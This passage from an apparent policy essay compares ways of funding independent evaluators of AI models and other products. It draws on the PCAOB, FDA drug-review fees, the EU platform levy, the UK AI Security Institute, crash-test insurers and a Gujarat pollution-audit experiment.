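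The PCAOB's total budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The accounting support fee fell by 18.4%, to $306 million. Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it.

Government spending rules can apply even to money that doesn't come from taxpayers. The White House budget office decided that automatic federal spending cuts applied to the PCAOB, which had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 and $20.6 million in 2026. The money held back in one year becomes available the next.

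The cuts may have removed some waste. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said that the PCAOB had underspent its budget by more than 7% a year on average since 2018, and that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025. George Botic, the acting chair, thought the smaller budget was enough for the PCAOB to do its job. But a future SEC could use the same power to punish strict inspections, though nothing here shows that the SEC was doing so in this case.

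The PCAOB also came close to abolition. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved its work to the SEC. A Senate draft would also have prevented the SEC from raising fees to pay for the extra work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, then found that the provision changed policy rather than the budget. It would therefore have needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains. This procedural rule saved the PCAOB without its supporters having to win a vote on whether it should exist.

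The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board as well as approving its budget. In January 2026 it named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) says that Logothetis spent forty years at EY, one of the large accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects, before retiring in 2019. His experience could help him recognise a poor audit, but it could also make him sympathetic to his former colleagues, which a funding rule cannot prevent.

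The PCAOB is still operating. In November 2026 it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). That month it also adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC approves it, the budget will have fallen by about 12% in two years.

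Some of the PCAOB's other work is shrinking or may move elsewhere. In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The SEC has set up a group to pursue misconduct by auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. A reasonable argument for that change is that the law keeps PCAOB investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant says that accounting firms drag out cases to delay publicity.

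### Drug-review fees and deadlines

Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of their products. In fiscal 2026, the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The fee doesn't depend on the FDA's decision, and the company can't choose its reviewers.

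But the companies help decide what the fees buy. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with industry over the goals it will meet in return. The most important goals are deadlines: the FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months and most priority applications within six. For many new drugs, these deadlines run from the end of a 60-day filing period. The current programme expires in September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose money that pays many of its reviewers, so the agency has a strong interest in reaching a deal.

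Industry and patients waiting for a useful drug have good reasons to want deadlines, but a deadline can also make a reviewer less careful. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the fee programme began, approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

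Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in the same journal. The drugs may also have differed in ways the study couldn't measure, since harder cases are more likely to run up against a deadline. The study is moderate evidence that deadlines affected safety, but much weaker evidence that fees did, because Congress could have imposed the same deadlines while funding the FDA entirely from taxes.

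For a fund that pays for AI evaluations, this suggests setting fees and timetables separately. Developers would want quick evaluations before a release, and they could ask for a deadline each time the fee came up for renewal. Kalkar and colleagues would allow an IVO to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If that rule covered limited time as well as limited access, an evaluator who ran out of time could say so instead of guessing.

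### The EU's fee on large platforms

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, lets the European Commission charge very large platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them according to how many people in the EU use each service. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year.

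Koivula and Tlaie also suggest a rate of 0.05%, but applying it to income has a very different effect. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and more of the bill falls on profitable companies. Meta has complained about this. An AI fund with the same cap could collect nothing from a leading developer that spent more than it earned, even if its models took the most work to evaluate.

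Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions in both cases because the Commission had set the method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to twelve months to give the Commission time to correct the error.

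The judgments didn't reject the principle of the levy or give the companies an immediate refund, but they show that the details of a formula need a secure legal basis. The workload bands that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be open to a similar challenge if the administrator created them after the law had passed. Writing the method into the law would make it easier to defend in court, but slower to update when the technology changes.

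### A pool based on a contract

The International Accord, an agreement on safety in clothing factories, operates without a levy. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed the first version, a binding contract under which the brands paid for independent inspections of their suppliers. Larger buyers paid more, up to $500,000 a year. The Accord hired the inspectors and published their reports, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.

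This comes closer to assigned testing than any of the three levies, because a factory couldn't choose its inspector. But the factories' customers, not the factories, paid for the inspections, and those customers had reputations to protect after Rana Plaza.

A contract can be enforced without a statute. In 2016, union federations took two brands to arbitration for failing to meet their contractual obligations, and both cases settled, one for $2.3 million. The unions were essential because a contract between the brands alone would have left enforcement to companies that might all prefer to relax it.

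The weakness is that nobody has to sign the contract, or renew it when it expires. Kalkar and colleagues make the same criticism of the Accord, and a similar one of the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta first put in $130 million to cover six years. It can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for the next payment.

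In 2020 the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to a new organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board has equal numbers of seats for factory owners, brands and unions. Owners may cooperate more with inspections that they help to run, but Kalkar and colleagues would not allow tested firms any board seats.

### Weaknesses that remain

A statutory levy prevents individual firms from bargaining over their tester's fee, but they can still argue over how the rules apply to them. A developer could describe a new model as a minor update to reach a cheaper band of a workload-based fee, or classify a data centre as ordinary cloud infrastructure to reduce a fee based on AI spending. A formula with fewer categories leaves less room for such arguments but charges some firms unfairly.

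Capture of the administrator is a more serious problem in an industry with few firms. Thousands of companies fund the PCAOB, and most have little reason to lobby over its budget. If five AI developers each paid a fifth of a fund's income, each would have much to gain from lobbying, and they could easily coordinate. Multi-year budgets and a large reserve would make it harder for developers to retaliate quickly, but would also protect a wasteful administrator from justified cuts.

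The administrator may pick the wrong tester. A developer usually knows which evaluators understand its systems, while an outside committee has to judge this from bids. Kalkar and colleagues would approve IVOs only for particular kinds of work, so that a specialist in classroom software couldn't automatically evaluate cyberattack capabilities, and would let several specialists form a consortium. Both measures help only if enough specialists exist, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the current supply of evaluators as small and closely tied to the staff of the leading AI companies. For a difficult job, a committee might have only two or three candidates, all with personal ties to the company's staff.

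Assignment can also weaken competition. Mandel worries that an average credit rater would get as much work as a good one, and that concern applies to any scheme that ignores quality. Competitive bids and quality reviews are a good answer if the administrator can judge quality. Grants for new entrants would help keep established IVOs from dividing up the work, although all the testers would now be selling to the same buyer.

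That makes capture of the administrator worse than capture by one client. In the earlier smoke-alarm example, the laboratory risked losing one client by being honest, at an expected cost of $800,000. Suppose instead that all its work, worth $40 million, comes from a fund. If honesty adds even a 5% chance that a captured administrator will stop hiring it, the expected cost is $2 million. The laboratory may also have to close if it loses the fund's business, whereas under vendor-pays it could look for clients to replace the one it lost.

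## The case for payment by governments, users, insurers or donors

Under both vendor-pays funding and a pooled levy, the tested industry provides the money, which gives it a reason to lobby over how much it pays and what the money buys. A third position is that the people a bad product would hurt, or someone acting for them, should pay. For smoke alarms, that could mean taxpayers, households, fire insurers or a charity.

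Governments, users, insurers and donors are attractive payers because they want to hear about faults. In the earlier inequality, *q* was the added chance of losing a client by reporting honestly. If a fire insurer pays the laboratory, a report that an alarm sounds too late makes the insurer more likely to hire the laboratory again. This makes *q* negative, and the laboratory gains nothing by being lenient.

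But the people at risk are usually too numerous and scattered to hire a laboratory themselves, so ministers, publishers, insurers or foundations have to do it for them, and all of these have their own interests.

### AI measurement as a public good

The main economic argument for government funding is that test results are a public good, meaning that many people can use them at once and it is hard to exclude those who haven't paid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this argument to AI benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks used to compare models.

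They treat a benchmark score as the model's true quality plus a systematic bias and random noise. The bias can arise when test questions leak into a model's training data. The noise depends on the benchmark's validity, *B*, which is how well its questions separate the best models from one another. The variance of the noise is proportional to 1/*B*², so halving the validity quadruples the variance.

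A benchmark becomes less valid as models improve, because a question that every leading model answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. Replacement questions must be near the limit of what the best models can answer, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises faster and faster as they get harder, so keeping a benchmark useful takes a growing budget.

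A private benchmark producer will spend too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose spending $*I* million on a benchmark is worth $20√*I* million to society. The best amount to spend is $100 million, which leaves society a net benefit of $100 million. A producer that captures half the value would spend only $25 million, and the net benefit would fall to $75 million.

This is a good argument for spending more than the market would, but a levy on developers could also supply the money. Esposito and Zhang call for "public or quasi-public investment", which could be funded by taxes or a levy. The argument for taxes is strongest for shared methods, since these benefit governments, insurers and future developers as well as today's developers.

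### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

The government funds AISI through its ordinary budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for AISI. At the time, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in the final year would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, about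 a sixth less than the 2025/26 budget.

The government changed that plan a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million but did not specify the period. The money would raise the annual budget to £100 million if spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027.

Ministers could also reduce the budget quickly. DSIT called its figures a guide and said it would move money away from investments that weren't delivering the expected outcomes. AISI has no protected income comparable to a statutory levy.

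AI developers can't cut AISI's budget, but they can refuse it access to their models because it has no legal power to demand it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

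*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was then testing the latest generation of AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

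*V* in the earlier inequality could stand for future access instead of future fees. A tester that fears losing access has a reason to soften its reports, whoever pays its staff. The September dispute isn't evidence that AISI did so, because the request came from the White House, which cited the security of US systems, rather than from a developer angry about a bad result.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a law to address this weakness. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI safety. It also recommends a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to require independent verification and to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Such a law would strengthen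 Britain's position, but most leading developers are based in the United States and China. If their governments forbade them to share a model, Britain could stop them selling it there but might still be unable to test it.

### Political control and public pay

A government can weaken a tester without cutting its budget. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

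CAISI has since changed its name. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried this would let politicians alter or mute its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

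The publication ban is the more serious problem for independence. CAISI kept testing models, but buyers and other governments could no longer learn from its reports. A government might suppress a bad result to protect its own country's developers, or publicise one to hurt a company it dislikes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's special conditions for state-owned laboratories reflect a similar concern.

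Low government salaries are another difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill in the House would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private employers.

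Kratsios suggests recruiting talented people for "tours of duty" in government. This would bring in current expertise, but a tester who expects to return to industry has the conflict of interest over future jobs described earlier. Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to protect the body that oversees AI evaluators from salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts. A body outside the civil service could pay higher salaries if it had income that ministers couldn't easily cut off.

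### Readers who pay for product tests

The German government founded Stiftung Warentest in 1964 and has supported it with public money, but it gets most of its income by selling its results. It accepts no advertising. It buys its samples in shops and sends them to outside laboratories, which work for it rather than for the manufacturers.

Selling many tests together reduces the free-rider problem. A magazine that published 100 tests a year at $50,000 each would need $5 million for testing, which 125,000 subscribers could cover by paying $40 each. A subscriber might use only three or four of the results and still think the magazine worth buying.

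No minister or company sets the part of the budget that comes from subscriptions. Readers can cancel, but a product failing a test gives them no reason to, since they pay to learn which products are bad. They are more likely to leave if the tests cover products they don't want. Manufacturers can still pressure the tester by suing. In 2014 Munich courts barred Stiftung Warentest from repeating a claim about the flavouring in a Ritter Sport chocolate bar. Courts should correct unfair reports, but the threat of a lawsuit may also lead a tester that can't afford a good defence to withdraw a fair report.

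This system depends on the product being on sale. For an unreleased product, Stiftung Warentest would again need samples from the manufacturer, which could refuse or impose conditions. Readers would also have less reason to pay for a report on something they couldn't yet buy.

Waiting until a toaster's release to test it usually does little harm, because the manufacturer can recall it. But developers can't reliably withdraw certain AI models once other people have widely copied and distributed them, according to evidence to the Commons committee noted by the Society for Computers and Law. Testing those models after release would be too late to prevent some of the harm.

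Even after release, buying access to an AI model is often unlike buying a toaster, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can close the tester's account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It also cites work arguing that many rigorous audits need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs.

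Readers also have more reason to pay for tests of risks to themselves than of risks to others. A household might pay to learn whether a chatbot gives accurate tax advice, but it has much less reason to pay to learn whether the chatbot would help a stranger build a weapon.

### Insurers and crash tests

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still pay for it. It buys cars, crashes them and publishes ratings. Its budget depends on what insurers agree to contribute, so carmakers can't cut it.

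Because insurers fund it, the IIHS can introduce tests that carmakers would rather avoid. In 2012 it began crashing cars at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that overlapped only a quarter of the car's front. Of the first eleven cars it tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings. A laboratory that relied on carmakers' fees would have had little reason to invent a test that most of its clients' cars would do poorly on.

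Insurers benefit from safer cars because they pay fewer claims, but only up to the limits of their policies. Suppose a crash causes $1 million of harm and the at-fault driver's policy covers $50,000. A better design that prevents 1,000 such crashes spares society $1 billion of harm and saves insurers $50 million, which is still enough to justify a lot of crash tests. Insurers save nothing by preventing harm that no policy covers.

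Insurers may not keep the savings for long, either. When claims fall permanently, competition should push premiums down, so drivers eventually get most of the benefit. Each insurer also has an incentive to let the others pay for the tests. Joint funding works best when the participating insurers cover most of the market and testing costs little compared with the claims it prevents.

Insurers are most likely to pay for AI tests that address frequent, moderate losses they cover, such as losses from data leaks or mistakes by customer-service software. They have much less reason to pay for tests that address rare catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns and may exclude such losses from its policies. Insurers may also fear lawsuits over a tester's verdicts, as UL's early backers did.

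### Joint sponsors and the Health Effects Institute

Donors can fund tests that readers and insurers have little reason to buy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) research on the health effects of air pollution. HEI, an American organisation founded in 1980, isn't an ordinary charity, but it shows how sponsors can give money without choosing the projects.

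HEI's Research Committee selects and oversees studies, and a separate Review Committee judges the finished work, so the people who chose a study don't have to decide whether it succeeded. Kalkar and colleagues describe both committees as independent of the sponsors and of each other.

The EPA's contribution depends on Congress and the agency's own priorities, while carmakers decide what industry gives. Either side could cause a large budget shortfall by withdrawing. But both have a reason to keep paying, because a jointly funded study is harder for the other side to dismiss in a dispute over regulation.

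After industry critics challenged two large American studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths, HEI commissioned a reanalysis of the data. The results, published in 2000, broadly confirmed the original findings. Because stricter pollution rules could be expensive for carmakers, this is good evidence that HEI could publish a result that some of its sponsors wouldn't like. One case can't show how often such sponsors influence which questions a research body asks.

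HEI's sponsors have partly opposed interests, which helps protect its independence. A fund paid for only by competing AI developers would lack that protection, because all of them might prefer easier tests. Adding government money could help, but not if the government mainly wanted its country's developers to succeed.

### Project grants and large donors

Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs the freedom to reach and publish its own conclusions, the means to run and repeat its tests, and an institution that can sustain the work over time. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access needed to run them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the ratings involve judgement, but the finding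 is consistent with AISI's experience with access.

Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as being under the evaluator's control because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Credits for computing or model use give the evaluator only partial control. HM Treasury says a new British biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so the conflict of interest is mild. A laboratory with the same funding that tested those companies' models would depend on them for up to two-thirds of its resources.

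Project grants give more control than credits do, but they pay for a particular piece of work. A standing test laboratory needs its staff, secure computers and up-to-date test questions before a developer offers it a model. Suppose the laboratory costs $4 million a year to run and a donor gives it $1 million for a six-month evaluation. The grant covers half the laboratory's costs for those six months and nothing afterwards. If the next important model arrives three months after the grant ends, some of the staff may have left.

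Project grants also tend to favour new questions. A proposal to repeat last year's test may look unoriginal, even though laboratories need to repeat tests to learn whether models have become safer. Grants work well for developing a new method or answering one specific question, but routine testing needs money for general running costs, preferably for several years at a time.

Large donors can provide that money, and METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, already relies on donors. But relying on a few large donors creates another conflict of interest. A laboratory that gets most of its income from one foundation is in much the same position as one with a single large client. It may hesitate to publish a finding that the foundation wouldn't like, even if the foundation has never complained about a result.

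The direction of the bias depends on the donor. A foundation that considers AI extremely dangerous may lose interest in a laboratory that keeps finding little danger, while a donor with a fortune in AI shares may prefer reassuring results. Readers of a laboratory's reports may not know which way to correct for this. An endowment would remove the need to please donors, but at a 4% annual payout a laboratory would need $250 million to spend $10 million a year. Outsiders would also find it harder to make a badly run laboratory improve.

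### Who can withdraw the money

The table compares the most likely threats to each source of income. The last column describes incentives, and doesn't imply that any of these payers has withdrawn money because of them.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it? | How fast? | After what kind of finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (AISI) | Ministers and the Treasury | During the year or at the next budget | One that embarrasses ministers or harms an industry they favour |
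| Readers (Stiftung Warentest) | Individual readers; the government for any public support | Gradually, as readers stop buying | Seldom a single bad result; more likely a series of tests that readers don't find useful |
| Insurers (IIHS) | The contributing insurers | When they next set their contributions | One that raises insurers' costs or draws them into lawsuits |
| Joint sponsors (HEI) | Congress, the EPA or carmakers | At the next budget or funding agreement | One that supports rules a sponsor opposes |
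| One large donor | The donor | Usually when the grant ends | One that conflicts with the donor's beliefs or investments |

Reader funding is the hardest to withdraw as punishment, because thousands of people would have to stop buying at once. But it works poorly for testing unreleased products and for harms to people other than the buyer. Government funding can cover both, which makes it the most practical of these options for testing AI models before release. To be independent, a government laboratory would need a multi-year budget, a legal right to see the models and the freedom to publish without a minister's permission. AISI has a multi-year spending plan, which ministers can change, but no legal right to see the models.

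## Does it matter who chooses and pays? Evidence from audits and inspections

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they took the choice of pollution auditor away from about half of 473 plants. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution, which few studies of testers can do.

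### The ordinary system

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because the state's pollution regulator had failed to enforce the legal limits through inspections. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

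The scheme included several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The regulator also punished polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had utilities cut off at least once at almost 10% of the plants.

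Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit. A full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some people in the trade said a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

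Rotation didn't prevent this, because a three-year limit still leaves an auditor with two renewals to lose.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers randomised the plants just before the 2009 audit season, then dropped those that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 in the reformed system and 240 in the ordinary one. Because the plants that kept the right to choose their auditor were picked at random, the two groups should have started out about equally dirty and equally inclined to cheat.

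| Part of the reform | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Fee | The plant negotiates and pays it | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None until the final season | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

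The study's funders supplied the pool's money, so plants in the reformed system didn't pay for their audits. The experiment therefore tested assigned auditors paid from donor funds rather than a levy. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to one of the funders, recommends charging the plants instead if the regulator adopts the system permanently.

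The back-check teams measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, typically ten days later. Auditors knew that one reading in five would get a back-check, but not which ones. In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for inaccuracy.

In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how much those readings varied. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings averaged 0.6 standard deviations too low for water and 0.2 too low for air would score −0.4. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter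 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

### Reported and actual pollution

The misreporting is easiest to see for particulate matter, an air pollutant. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range.

Back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor would have had no reason to hide a very low reading from a paying client, so this suggests that many auditors wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

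In the ordinary system, auditors reported nearly 85% of readings across eight air and water pollutants as within the limit, compared with 56% in back-checks. The reform reduced this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued in the reformed system, where auditors reported particulate readings just under the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

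The evidence suggests that the reform did not produce this result by attracting more honest audit firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, a given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it.

About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, often because they claimed to be exempt, and the reform did not clearly change that share. A regulator can treat a missing report as a bad sign, as buyers do with missing certificates in Stahl and Strausz's model, only if it knows which plants had to file. Gujarat's regulator had no definitive list of them.

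### Did the plants pollute less?

Survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audit visits. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit, compared with fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

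A few extreme readings in the ordinary group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers hired retired staff of the regulator to carry out extra inspections. This raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections per plant a year and more than doubled the number of citations for violations. In preliminary results, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The estimates are too uncertain to show that improved audits work better than extra inspections.

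Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the audit reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Back-checks were a modest part of the cost, at about $180 per plant per year. The researchers had no good estimates of the harm from pollution in Gujarat, so they used the pollution charges that China and Colombia levy instead. They say in their report to the funder that they can't rule out a net benefit of zero.

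### Which part of the reform did the work?

The reform changed four of the six decisions covered by "who pays": who supplied the money, chose the auditor, set the fee and renewed the job. It also added back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment shows only that the package worked. It can't show what would happen if plants paid auditors assigned by the regulator, or if plants kept choosing their auditors but back-checks became routine.

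The experiment didn't test whether the parts of the reform depend on one another, but Duflo and colleagues plausibly argue that they do. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent them. Random assignment won't produce good audits if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

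The timing of the accuracy pay also provides some evidence of its effect. In the reformed system, reported pollution fell during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped when accuracy pay began. After allowing for the trend, the jump was 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system, slightly more than the 0.22 by which the reform had raised reported pollution at the start. Assignment, the flat fee and back-checks seem to have made auditors more truthful, and accuracy pay seems to have added to that effect.

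But the researchers didn't randomise the start of accuracy pay, and other things changed around the same time. They reassigned auditors, and the number of audit firms working in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27. They also showed auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings. Learning that their readings were being scored could have caused part of the jump even without a bonus.

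The main result, an 80% fall in false reports of compliance, comes from the final season of the second year, when accuracy pay was already in force. A regulator that copied everything except the accuracy pay might not see a fall that large.

There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve reporting. In the final season, the researchers began back-checking plants in the ordinary system without telling the auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at their other plants in that system. They probably realised that someone might now check their work there. If so, back-checks help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

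The higher fee probably achieved little by itself. Assigned auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than plants usually paid, but taking all the measurements cost them an estimated 26,000 rupees more than taking none, so for the average auditor, honest work under the reform was no more profitable than inventing readings had been before. The extra money also did not make firms more careful in general, because the same firms kept filing less truthful reports in the ordinary system.

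### Factory audits for global brands

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that supply global brands. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, counting violations of the brands' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and emergency exits. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or an intermediary, such as its agent, paid for others.

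Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid for the audit, as critics of vendor-pays would predict. They were mainly interested in the auditors' experience, training and gender, and included the payer as a control variable.

The study's statistical model compares each factory with itself at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not produce the result. This deals fairly well with the obvious rival explanation, which is that factories that pay for their own audits are different. They might, for example, be better run and have fewer violations to find.

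Factories also had little say in who paid, because brands nearly always decided. Short and colleagues' interviewees said the decision didn't depend on a factory's attitude, its violations or how fast it was improving. Factories sometimes commissioned and paid for audits to get certified to an outside standard, but the study's results held when the researchers excluded audits that followed outside protocols.

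Differences between brands are harder to rule out. A brand that pays for its own audits may care more about working conditions and want a stricter inspection. The model controls for this only roughly, by including how many of the auditors the brand had trained. Nobody back-checked the audits, so a low count could also mean that the factory had improved by the time it paid. This is moderate evidence that payment affects results even when the customer orders the audit, and it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat that the reform as a whole worked.

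Auditors also found fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. That person may have become friendly with the managers or kept looking for the same problems as last time. Steady improvement at the factory is a less likely explanation, because the analysis controls for the number of previous audits. Sending different auditors may therefore help even if they work for the same company.

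Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so replacing a returning expert with a newcomer could make an audit worse. A short list of violations therefore isn't proof of a conflict of interest, since the auditors may have missed some.

### Vehicle emission tests

Where drivers choose the garage that tests their car's emissions, a garage that fails a car may lose a customer. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) found that garages with more local competitors gave more lenient results. Short and colleagues cite it among studies that link economic conflicts of interest to lax auditing.

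Unlike the other two studies, which compare payers, this one compares cases that differ in how easily the customer can go elsewhere. In the earlier inequality, a second garage across the road raises *q*, the added chance of losing a client by reporting honestly.

Location could instead explain higher pass rates. Garages tend to cluster where there are many drivers, and drivers in busy or wealthy areas may own newer cars. Those cars would pass more often even if every garage were honest, so a fair comparison must account for the age and type of car.

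Drivers' own choices could bias the comparison in the other direction. If owners of dirty cars seek out lenient garages, those garages will test more dirty cars, and their pass rates will look less suspicious than they should.

The finding suggests that adding testers to a vendor-pays market can make each one more lenient, which weakens the argument that competition keeps private laboratories efficient.

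### What applies to a well-staffed laboratory

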